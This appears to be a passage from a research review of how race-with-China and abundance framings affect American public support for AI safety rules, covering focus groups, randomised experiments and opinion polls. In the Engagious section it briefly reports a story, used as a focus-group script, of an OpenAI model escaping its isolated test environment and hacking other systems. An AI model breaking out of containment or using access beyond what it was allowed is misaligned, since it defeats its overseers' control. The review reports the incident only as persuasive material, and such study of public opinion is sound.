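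The later studies are no better as evidence that the scenario has no effect. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on the seven-point scale, a study with 20 people in each group could reliably detect only changes of about 1.1 points or more. An average above 6 can't rise that far, so a study could have found no significant effect even if the scenario had persuaded every participant to agree as strongly as possible.

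In the second of the later studies, 90% of conservatives authorised the strike, compared with 20% of liberals, a difference large enough to stand out even in a small sample. The two groups' attitudes to cooperation were statistically indistinguishable, although a sample of this size could easily hide a moderate difference. As in the 2018 survey, willingness to confront China did not seem to rule out willingness to cooperate with it.

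### Message tests in 2025 and 2026

Advocacy groups and message-testing firms have since tried many arguments about AI on the public. They usually want to find the most persuasive message, so they tend to compare messages with each other rather than with no message.

The China argument came up in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about a script as they listen. Engagious held separate sessions in July and August 2026 for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The main script began with present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then covered possible catastrophes and six proposed measures. These included government testing of AI systems, a switch to turn them off in a crisis and tighter controls on chip exports.

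Conservatives worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men made the standard argument that a race leaves no room for safety rules, objecting that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Yet most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They resemble the conditional cooperators in the laboratory games, who gave more if others did. The race gave them a reason to reject limits on Americans alone, and perhaps also to want limits that applied to everyone.

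However, this finding comes from very few people. The men who raised the objection were a subset of one of the four groups, and Engagious gives neither their number nor the size of the groups. There was also no control group, so the script may not have caused the men's concern about China.

The tests provide more evidence about what makes danger believable. In the first round, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second round replaced these citations with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its isolated test environment and hacked others, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious reports that this story was much more persuasive and that it horrified many participants, most of whom hadn't heard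 of it. If race talk can increase support for safety by making AI seem dangerous, describing a real accident may do so more effectively, without presenting anyone as a rival to beat.

Engagious also tried an opposing script that promised great improvements in health, longevity, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of the claims.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested a message about winning on a much larger sample. Their survey for the Institute for Family Studies covered almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in six states. Respondents saw statements by five public figures, in random order and without the speakers' names. In one, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that the United States must "do everything we can to help our companies win", remove red tape and have the most AI infrastructure.

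Among voters, 35% agreed with Sacks's statement and 21% disagreed. More agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment (60%) and with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man (44%). Altman's promise of enormous gains from faster scientific progress did slightly better than Sacks's statement, with 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing. Voters split almost evenly on the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing.

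Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are sceptical of calls to accelerate AI. That is a fair reading of the contrast with the pope, but more people agreed than disagreed with Sacks, and over 40% did neither. His statement combined several ideas, so a voter could like the idea of American companies winning but dislike removing red tape, or the reverse. The passage shown to respondents didn't name China, so the survey didn't test the argument that a hostile rival makes speed necessary. Since everyone saw all five statements, the survey measured how much people liked each one, not whether hearing it changed their views on regulation.

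The same survey contained a randomised experiment on a different subject. Respondents learned of a Democratic or Republican candidate who held one of three positions, and said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for that person. Candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children gained support from both sides. In the states where Donald Trump had done best, Republican candidates lost support if they favoured pre-emption, a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. The Institute for Family Studies had itself campaigned against pre-emption. The experiment left out the usual justification for the policy, that a patchwork of state laws would help China win. Giving half of the respondents that justification would have shown directly whether race framing can increase support for an unpopular measure.

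In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages about AI's risks that would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 using maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random from a set of 18. These choices produce a ranking that avoids the problem of some people rating everything highly.

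The 18 messages covered six themes, with three on each. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. No theme dealt with China or a race, so the study offers no direct evidence about either.

Trippenbach and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They found that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which they attribute to a concern with security. These groups might be the most receptive to a warning about a military race, but they might respond by wanting stronger American weapons. If a message about a race is supposed to build support for safety by making people fear the end of humanity, the low score for existential risk suggests that the message would have to overcome considerable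 indifference.

The method can only rank messages against each other, so it can't show that the best one would persuade anybody to sign a petition or that the worst one would have no effect. In the researchers' focus groups, people who cared a lot about their jobs rarely connected that concern with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Newer randomised studies

No published study appears to have randomly varied whether a message mentions an AI race and then measured people's support for AI safety. Forced-choice polls don't measure this effect. For example, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) asked all respondents to choose between stricter rules and a lead over China. Experiments with optimistic articles about AI vary the promised benefits, but not whether AI development is described as a race.

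Larger randomised studies have examined other questions. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about their knowledge of AI and automation and the economic effects they expected. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between possible systems of regulation whose features varied at random. It also found that people who considered AI a high risk were more supportive of regulation, whereas political ideology made no difference. Support for regulation was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. This makes it unlikely that years of hearing about a race have made the American and Chinese publics hostile to rules, although support might have been higher without such talk.

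AI Impacts' somewhat older study, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, compared how much different arguments raised people's estimates of the danger from AI. One of the weakest was "multiagent dynamics", which usually means competition that leads to results none of the competitors want. The strongest were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as events moving too fast. A race could be described either way, so a speaker using it as a warning might do better to stress the speed than the logic of competition.

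The closest existing experiment was conducted in China. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports a randomised online study that reminded Chinese internet users of their country's technological conflict with the United States, including the competition in AI. The reminder made people more willing to share their personal data.

This is some evidence that thinking about a technological rival can make people give up a protection they would otherwise keep, but it is only indirect evidence about AI safety. Sharing data is a private decision that may feel like a contribution to the national effort, whereas a rule on testing AI systems constrains companies. The reminder was also about a conflict in which many Chinese people may feel that the United States is treating their country unfairly, and that resentment could have a different effect from the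 hope of winning a race.

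## Experiments with hopeful messages about AI

Talk of AI's benefits could weaken support for safety rules even if it mentions no rival, because people who like a technology may see less need to control it. But people can like AI and still want rules for it. For example, a patient may be glad that AI reads her scans quickly and still want an inspector to check the software. In three randomised experiments, Americans read hopeful or worrying texts about AI, and two of the experiments measured their views on regulation as well as on AI itself.

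### From a single sentence to a news article

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read a "social progress" sentence, which said that AI could make people safer, improve their lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another group read a "Pandora's box" sentence, which said that AI was dangerous and disruptive and might end humanity. A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

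The researchers measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the warning, 2.55 after both and 2.50 with neither. Only the difference between the hopeful sentence and the warning was statistically significant, and it was small (0.17 standard deviations).

Some participants also saw pictures of household assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, of friendly robots or of murderous AIs from films. The pictures made no difference on their own. Average support was highest (2.70) when the hopeful sentence came with the household assistants and lowest (2.22) when the warning came with the murderous AIs. These extremes are probably partly due to chance, because there were 16 combinations of text and picture and each average came from only about 120 people.

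Bingaman and colleagues didn't ask about regulation, so their results concern only whether people like AI. Someone who opposes banning AI may still want strict rules for it.

Another team tested much longer texts in a May 2024 survey of 3,165 Americans. One group read a 426-word mock news article about how AI would improve everyone's life through more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and teaching tailored to each student. A second group read an article of similar length about AI's risks in the same areas. The control group read only a definition of AI.

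Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The hopeful article raised their expectations of AI's effects on daily life by 0.40 points and their support for developing it by 0.24. The warning lowered expectations by 0.80 points and support by 0.67.

The researchers had predicted that the hopeful article would also make people think federal regulation less important, but it had no significant effect. The warning raised people's ratings of the importance of regulation by 0.21 points. After the warning, people also agreed more strongly that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, while the hopeful article left their agreement unchanged.

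The comparisons with the control group may be skewed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a test the control group didn't have to pass. They ended up with 829 people in the hopeful group, 877 in the warning group and 1,330 in the control group. The readers who passed the test may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group.

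### A promise of lower energy use

A third experiment seems to support the fear of complacency. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Two others read that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries. Within each pair, one text cited a scientific study and the other a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

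The messages strongly affected what people believed about AI and the environment. The hopeful texts raised the belief that AI would be good for the environment by 20.5 points, and the warnings lowered it by 29.4, on a scale from −100 to 100 where the control group averaged 8.5. The hopeful texts also increased support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points.

The positive messages had a much weaker effect on support for regulation. Support was 4.2 points lower than in the control group, a difference that missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.069) even with a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction. The results are consistent with anything from a fall of about ten points to a rise of about one, although the effect is reported in the paper's summary as a fall. The control group averaged 42 on this question, so even a ten-point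 fall would leave most of the support in place.

The hopeful text that cited a news article produced a significant fall of 6.0 points (p = 0.034). But the text that cited a scientific study was almost identical, and the source made no reliable difference to people's policy opinions, so the combined figure for the two texts is the better estimate. The warnings significantly increased support for regulation, by 5.4 points.

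The rule was stricter environmental regulation of AI companies. The hopeful texts claimed that AI would reduce emissions, which gave readers a direct reason to think the rule less necessary. A promise of new medicines gives no comparable reason to stop worrying that an AI system might escape its developers' control.

### Warmer opinions and the same rules

The next table shows each change in the three experiments as a percentage of the full scale. "Opinion of AI" means support for AI in the first row, AI's expected effects on daily life in the second, and its expected effects on the environment in the third.

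| Experiment | Opinion of AI, hopeful text | Opinion of AI, warning | Support for regulation, hopeful text | Support for regulation, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, 2020 (Bingaman and colleagues) | +2.3 (not significant) | −2.3 (not significant) | Not asked | Not asked |
| Mock news article, 2024 | +6.7 | −13.3 | No significant change | +3.5 |
| Energy text, 2025 (Brodeur and colleagues) | +10.3 | −14.7 | −2.1 (not significant) | +2.7 |

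The two results on hopeful texts and regulation are compatible. A fall of 2.1% of the scale would be about 0.13 points on the seven-point scale in the 2024 survey, which could reliably detect only changes of about 0.2 points or more. Hopeful messages may therefore reduce the demand for regulation slightly or not at all, and neither experiment found any sign that they increase it.

The warnings affected opinions of AI more than the hopeful messages did, which fits the common finding that bad news influences people more than good news. Differences between the texts may also have contributed. For example, Brodeur and colleagues' warning was about AI in general, while their hopeful text was mostly about buildings.

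All three experiments measured opinions immediately after a single message. They did not test whether hearing about abundance for years has a larger effect, or whether people who still say they want rules would take any action to get them.

### When imagining success replaces effort

Some psychological research suggests that hopeful messages could make people less willing to spend time or money on a cause, even if their opinions stay the same.

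*The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future* (Oettingen and Mayer, 2002) distinguished expectations from fantasies. A person with a positive expectation thinks a good outcome is likely, while a person with a positive fantasy enjoys imagining it, however likely it is. In one of the paper's four studies, 83 male students in Munich estimated their chances of finding a suitable job and reported how often they had pleasant and unpleasant daydreams about starting work. Two years later, the researchers reached 40 of them.

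Students who had expected to succeed received more job offers and earned more. Those whose daydreams had been mostly pleasant received fewer offers, earned less and sent out fewer applications. Oettingen and Mayer found similar patterns among students with a crush, students facing an exam and patients recovering from hip replacements. But because nobody was randomly assigned to daydream, another trait, such as a dislike of hard work, could explain both the pleasant fantasies and the lack of effort.

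*Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) reports experiments in which people were told what to imagine. In one, 164 female students wrote about wearing a beautiful pair of high-heeled shoes. Half wrote only pleasant thoughts, and half also questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise as people prepare for effort, fell by 1.7 millimetres of mercury in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the second. In another experiment, students told to imagine an ideal week felt less energetic than students told only to imagine the week. Among the 40 who came back seven days later to report on their week, those who had imagined an ideal one had accomplished less.

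These effects are small or come from small samples, and their topics are far from AI policy. A third paper comes closer because it measured whether people would make a sacrifice to solve someone else's problem. In *Positive fantasies dampen charitable giving when many resources are demanded* (Kappes, Sharma and Oettingen, 2013), 81 students read about people in Sierra Leone who lacked pain medication. Half vividly imagined the crisis solved in the best possible way, and half described the solution factually. The researchers then asked each student to donate either $1 or $25.

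| Request | Agreed after imagining an ideal solution | Agreed after a factual description |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 75% | 55% |
| $25 | 5% | 29% |

The difference was significant for the large request but not for the small one. In a second experiment, with 133 students, those who had imagined the crisis solved pledged an average of 0.06 hours a week to a charity that still had most of its work to do, while those who had done an unrelated task pledged 0.64 hours. When the charity had already made good progress, the two groups pledged almost the same amount. Kappes and colleagues found a similar pattern in a third experiment, which asked 172 adults to give five or 60 minutes of their time after a hurricane.

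If hopeful messages about AI have the same effect, people who have just pictured a world without disease might sign a petition for safety testing but reject a law that delayed new drugs by a year. However, the groups in the $25 condition were so small that 5% was one student and 29% was six. An exact test, which suits such small groups better than the paper's method, gives a p-value of about 0.09.

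Later work adds little independent support. *From Feeling Good to Doing Good* (Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2019) concludes that positive fantasies make people feel accomplished and happy but lead to low effort and little success. However, Oettingen helped produce the original findings, and there appears to be no large independent replication of the charity experiments.

The instructions in these experiments also differed from most speeches about AI. Participants spent several minutes inventing their own scenes, whereas someone who hears a forecast that AI will cure cancer may simply come to think a cure is more likely. In Oettingen and Mayer's studies, people who thought a good outcome was likely tended to put in more effort.

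### When imagining a better society prompts action

Other psychologists have found that imagining an ideal society can make people want to change their own. Fernando, Burden and Ferguson report three studies of this in *Functions of Utopia*. In the first, people who thought more about utopias were more inclined to work for change, criticise society and take comfort in the imagined world (compensation). In the second, prompting people to think about a utopia strengthened their intentions to change and criticise society. The third provided evidence that this effect comes from mental contrasting, in which people imagine the ideal and then compare the present with it.

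*Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, a later review that draws on these findings, argues that a utopia's most basic function is to offer an alternative to existing society. It adds that a dystopia can also guide people by showing them what to avoid.

In climate research, imagining either a good or a bad future has been linked to greater willingness to act. Bosone, Thiriot and colleagues (2024) found in *Visioning Sustainable Futures* that positive visions of a low-carbon world increased people's intentions to act, both alone and with others. In another pair of studies, thinking about a good future increased intentions to act by making people hopeful. The first of these studies found mixed evidence about bad futures, but in the second, imagining a bad future was associated with more fear and, through that fear, greater willingness to act.

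These results conflict less with the research on fantasies than they first appear to. The utopia and climate studies mostly measured intentions, which take little effort to state, and Kappes and colleagues found that fantasies did not reduce people's willingness to give when they were asked for only a dollar. Both lines of research also suggest that people act when they notice how far the present is from the future they imagine. Someone who only enjoys imagining that future may feel as if the work is already done.

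According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (2021), mental contrasting, which means imagining a good outcome and then thinking about the obstacles to it, can turn a fantasy into a goal. People who expect to succeed then commit fully, while people who expect to fail postpone the goal or give it up. FORRT's *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit*, an entry in a database of replications, records a 2026 attempt to repeat one of the original experiments. Among people with low expectations, mental contrasting had no significantly different effect from an irrelevant exercise. That result casts doubt on the claim about people who expect to fail and is a reason for caution about the wider theory, though it doesn't test whether pleasant fantasies reduce effort.

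If contrast does drive action, the effect of a hopeful speech about AI should depend on which obstacle the speaker names. A listener who hears about a cure for Alzheimer's disease has a reason to support testing if the speaker then mentions unreliable models, but a reason to oppose it if the speaker mentions slow regulators instead. Fernando and colleagues found that utopian thinking makes people want change, but this doesn't show whether they would want safer AI or faster AI.

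### The case for hopeful safety advocacy

Some people who worry about AI risk think that their side neglects hope. One safety advocate argues in an online essay that the public rarely hears what humanity would gain if AI went well, because nearly all films and popular books about AI are bleak. The advocate says that others in the field should keep their warnings but talk more about benefits such as cures, better harvests, a personal tutor for every child and less suffering for animals.

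One objection is that warnings would be more effective than hopeful messages because of loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. According to the essay, however, psychologists established this tendency using small gambles with known odds. It may not carry over to a choice between extinction and a flourishing civilisation, where nobody knows the odds and the outcomes are hard to imagine.

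The essay's positive evidence comes from two other fields. In climate communication, the psychologist Per Espen Stoknes has argued that constant talk of disaster leads to guilt, denial and disengagement. In health, a 2012 analysis of many studies found that messages about benefits were better than messages about harms at promoting preventive behaviour, such as exercising or giving up smoking. The essay also predicts that hopeful stories will attract talented people to safety work and help countries cooperate, because a shared dream can provide common ground.

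The AI experiments give this argument little support so far. In both experiments that asked about regulation, the warning increased support for it and the hopeful text did not. If the warnings made some people give up in despair, there were too few of them to reverse the average effect. But the experiments didn't measure donations, career choices or attitudes to cooperation with other countries, which are among the things the essay is meant to change. Disengagement might also take years of bad news to develop.

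A deeper problem with the comparison to health and climate messages is that the benefits in those messages come from the precaution. A smoker hears that she will breathe more easily if she quits, and people asked to support climate policies hear that their city will be cleaner. Cures and cheap food, by contrast, are benefits of AI itself, so a hopeful story about them could accidentally strengthen the cost-of-delay argument.

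A closer equivalent to the smoking message would present the benefits of AI as a result of safety. An advocate could say that patients will get treatments designed by AI only if doctors have good reason to trust them, or that a single disaster could set medicine back by decades. This version keeps the good future but presents carelessness as the obstacle to it, in line with the research on mental contrasting. The message also has to be believable, because an audience that thinks safety testing is hopeless, or that companies will keep the benefits for themselves, has little reason to respond.

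### Promises of post-scarcity

No published experiment appears to have tested how a promise of post-scarcity affects support for AI safety. Larger studies have tested other kinds of messages about AI. For instance, FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments, with a total of 7,867 Americans, on messages that explained what AI is and how it can reproduce society's biases.

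Telling people that AI could cut the energy used by buildings by 8% is a poor test of how they would respond to the promise of a world without scarcity. People can believe the smaller promise without changing their view of how powerful AI is. But AI that could end poverty and disease would have to be extremely capable, and some people might conclude that it needed unusually strict controls. Others might fear losing their jobs in an economy where AI does all the work. Either reaction could make a grand promise increase support for regulation, even though modest ones did not.

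It could also have the opposite effect, because people lose more by waiting for a cure than by waiting for an efficient thermostat. Many people may not believe the promise, as happened in Engagious's focus groups. The promise might then have no effect, or might reduce trust in the companies that make it.

No experiment appears to have tested a promise of abundance that depends on safety. In Brodeur and colleagues' hopeful texts, the 40% saving required efficiency policies as well as AI. That condition had nothing to do with making AI safe, and every hopeful group read it, so its separate effect is unknown. Bingaman and colleagues showed one group both a hopeful sentence and a sentence about danger, but they didn't say that avoiding the danger was the way to reach the benefits.

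Researchers could test this by giving one group a description of post-scarcity and another the same description plus a statement that post-scarcity depends on careful testing. A third group would read only about testing, and a fourth would read nothing. Participants could then say how long a delay they would accept, or choose whether to give part of their payment to a safety organisation, which would measure behaviour as well as opinion. If the effect on support for rules were as small as the 4.2 points Brodeur and colleagues estimated, detecting it reliably would take about 2,000 people per group, compared with roughly 430 in theirs.

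## Opinion polls on safety, winning and expected benefits

Few experiments have tested how describing AI development as a race or a source of abundance affects people's opinions, but pollsters have asked more than 20,000 Americans about AI since the start of 2025. Their results can look contradictory. In some polls, four out of five people put safety ahead of speed, while in another, people were split over whether slowing down is worth the risk of falling behind.

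Much of the disagreement between polls comes from the format of their questions. In a forced choice, people must pick one of two goals, such as stricter rules or a lead over China. When they rate the importance of each goal separately, they can call both essential.

### Choosing between safety and the lead

In April 2026, Change Research polled 2,702 registered voters, and most preferred stricter AI rules even if China might move ahead of the United States. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them favoured it than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 poll of 2,299 voters, most chose stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, but most also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down. Change Research names no outside sponsor for either poll. It gives no percentages for the majorities that preferred stricter rules, so they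 could be narrow or overwhelming.

In other polls, large majorities favoured caution over speed. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, about 80% favoured a careful approach to manage AI's risks, and 20% preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American leadership in technology. In that survey, 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

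The margin was much smaller in a March 2026 poll from Napolitan News (2026), in which 43% thought the bigger risk was limited regulation and 33% thought it was strict regulation that might allow countries like China to lead. Politico's September 2026 poll was closer still. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and potentially fall behind, to reduce that risk.

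| Poll | Cautious answer | Competitive answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Have stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Avoid stricter rules and protect the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
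| Napolitan News | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation that might let China lead is the bigger risk | 43% to 33% |
| Politico | Slowing down is acceptable, even if the country may fall behind | Slowing down is not acceptable | Split |

Respondents tend to favor caution by smaller margins when the question ties it to a clearer loss. In Gallup's question, caution only meant taking more time. Fox News mentioned China in the competitive answer but attached no drawback to the careful one, so voters could choose care without agreeing to come second. Napolitan News and Politico both presented the possible loss of the lead as a consequence of caution. Politico also asked about slowing down, which is a bigger step than adding rules. People can support stricter rules and still believe their country will keep its lead, but it is harder to believe that a country can slow down and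 stay just as far ahead.

Politico's result looks especially dependent on its wording when compared with Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in the same month. In that poll, 30% of adults wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The option to stop did not include a warning about other countries. The poll also found that 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, while 9% opposed it.

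These comparisons are only suggestive, because the polls also differed in their samples, dates and answer options. In the Napolitan News poll, for example, nearly a quarter of respondents took neither side, and 57% of the rest chose the cautious answer.

People can also fear a Chinese lead in AI without wanting rapid development. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, more people said the greater risk to American safety was the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI than said it was rapid AI development at home. The group advised its readers that the threat from China could soften support for restrictions, but acknowledged that only a minority favoured rapid development.

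### Rating each goal separately

Support for American leadership in AI is much higher when the question involves no trade-off. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a spring 2025 survey that asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of that leadership from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Of those surveyed, 72% gave a rating of at least 6, and 37% gave a 10. The researchers called this a "resounding yes" to the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win.

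A year later, the Pew Research Center, whose main funder is the Pew Charitable Trusts, surveyed 3,488 adults and reported a less enthusiastic main result. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. In the survey's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22% answered "extremely" important, 21% "very", 34% "somewhat", 13% "not too" and 9% "not at all".

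Most of the apparent gap between the two surveys disappears when the cut-off is similar:

| Survey | High importance | At least moderate importance |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2025 | 44% (a rating of 9 or 10) | 72% (6 or more) |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | 43% (extremely or very important) | 77% (at least somewhat important) |

Gallup found that 79% thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others, which also fits the right-hand column. So the public probably didn't lose interest in AI leadership between 2025 and 2026. About three-quarters of Americans would like their country to lead, and somewhat fewer than half feel strongly about it.

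Americans are more likely to prioritise controlling AI than promoting innovation or competing with China. A polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in September 2026. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half gave promoting innovation the same importance, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) adds that only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

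A survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants protection from AI companies, produced a similar ranking. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that more respondents supported safeguards and copyright than agreed that American leadership over China in technology was important. The sponsor had an obvious interest in this result, but it is consistent with the other polls.

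The answer options in a poll can make people look more worried about a race than they are. Verasight's *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race* (2025) found that 60% of 1,509 Americans were at least somewhat concerned about foreign nations winning. Respondents could say they were somewhat, very, extremely or "not at all" concerned, or that they were unfamiliar with the subject. Slightly worried people had no milder option than "somewhat", so they were counted in the 60%. Only a third of respondents were very or extremely concerned.

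Separate ratings of winning and safety don't show which goal people would give up, but a survey that asks about both can show how many people hold both. In Gallup's survey, 79% wanted their country to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if that slowed development. At least 59% must therefore have wanted to lead and still keep the rules.

### Eight questions about oversight

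The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours government oversight of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. It asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78% (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

| Question | For oversight | Against it, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
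| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

The AI Policy Institute says that most of its policy questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it, but the full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the question with the highest support did not. Its "no regulation" option made users solely responsible for illegal activity and gave no reason to prefer this, such as faster progress or competition with China. The other option was presented as a way to stop AI from helping to build bioweapons or escaping human control.

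The question with the lowest support did include an objection. Voters read that government testing might give officials too much influence over private companies and "slow down American AI development". This could explain the lower support, or some people may dislike officials testing products more than they dislike rules.

The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. In the published questionnaire, the national security question is the first of eight. The question with 78% support comes after three statements about keeping AI under control, which 82% to 86% of voters endorsed. People who have just agreed that there should be an off switch may find it awkward to choose no regulation a few questions later.

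The alternative offered can change a poll result even more. Voters preferred a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safeguards to the same ban by 66% to 21%. Campaigners on either side could therefore misrepresent support for a ban by publishing only the result that suits them.

Shared international safety standards had 55% support, less than any of the eight oversight measures. The question included a warning from opponents that American progress would slow "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". The lower support is consistent with race talk weakening support for safety, but the warning also mentioned foreign influence over American companies, and voters may prefer domestic rules. Safety review still won by 50 points in the question that set it against AI opportunity, where the argument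 for opportunity included staying ahead of foreign competitors.

One question came close to setting race and abundance against each other. It asked which goal voters prioritised more in AI policy:

- Keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, which 71% chose.
- Giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public, which 17% chose.

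The question doesn't compare the two descriptions fairly, because voters who wanted AI's benefits had to choose freedom for developers as well. The popular answer also combined two ideas, and keeping dangerous technology from enemies may appeal to people who have no interest in being first.

### Party and age

Republicans care more than Democrats about winning. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought American leadership was extremely or very important. Fewer Republicans than Democrats believed that China was ahead (30% compared with 43%), so that belief doesn't seem to explain the difference.

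Democrats are more worried than Republicans about AI itself. In the poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll for The Economist, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

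The gap between the parties is much smaller when pollsters describe a particular safeguard. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation. Republicans were more supportive of measures to do with security:

| Measure | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI for adversary nations | 72% | 61% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 65% | 56% |
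| Cybersecurity requirements for AI developers | 71% | 65% |
| Government-led safety standards | 61% | 67% |
| Shared international safety standards | 49% | 55% |

The survey included only about 350 Democrats and 340 Republicans. Given how the institute weighted their answers, a gap of less than about ten points could be due to chance, and only the gap on export controls is larger. But other polls have found similar differences. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, about 60% of Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulating AI, while about 60% of Republicans wanted it to act alone.

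These results suggest that people who see AI as a national rivalry may support safety measures that also protect against a rival. Testing models for their ability to help with cyberattacks, for example, can appeal both to people who fear China and to people who fear AI. An international agreement is less likely to appeal to people who fear China, because it depends on China's cooperation.

The party gap widens again when the question is about the government's record. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. With Donald Trump in office, Republicans may take this question as an invitation to criticise him. They may be more willing to support a new safeguard than to say that his administration should already have introduced it.

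Differences between age groups also hint that mentioning China can change who supports caution. Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 and over considered American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of people under 30. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, where the fast option was a way to stay ahead of China, voters under 30 were more likely than voters over 65 to choose the careful option. Older voters were more cautious in the May 2026 poll, when Fox News asked voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation. In that poll, 88% of older voters chose protection, compared with 66% of those under 30.

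The same firms ran both Fox News polls in much the same way, and about 80% of voters overall chose caution each time. Perhaps the mention of China made older voters more willing to hurry, while younger voters were attracted by innovation but not moved by the rivalry. However, each age group was small, and the questions also differed in other ways.

### Safety or innovation in seven countries

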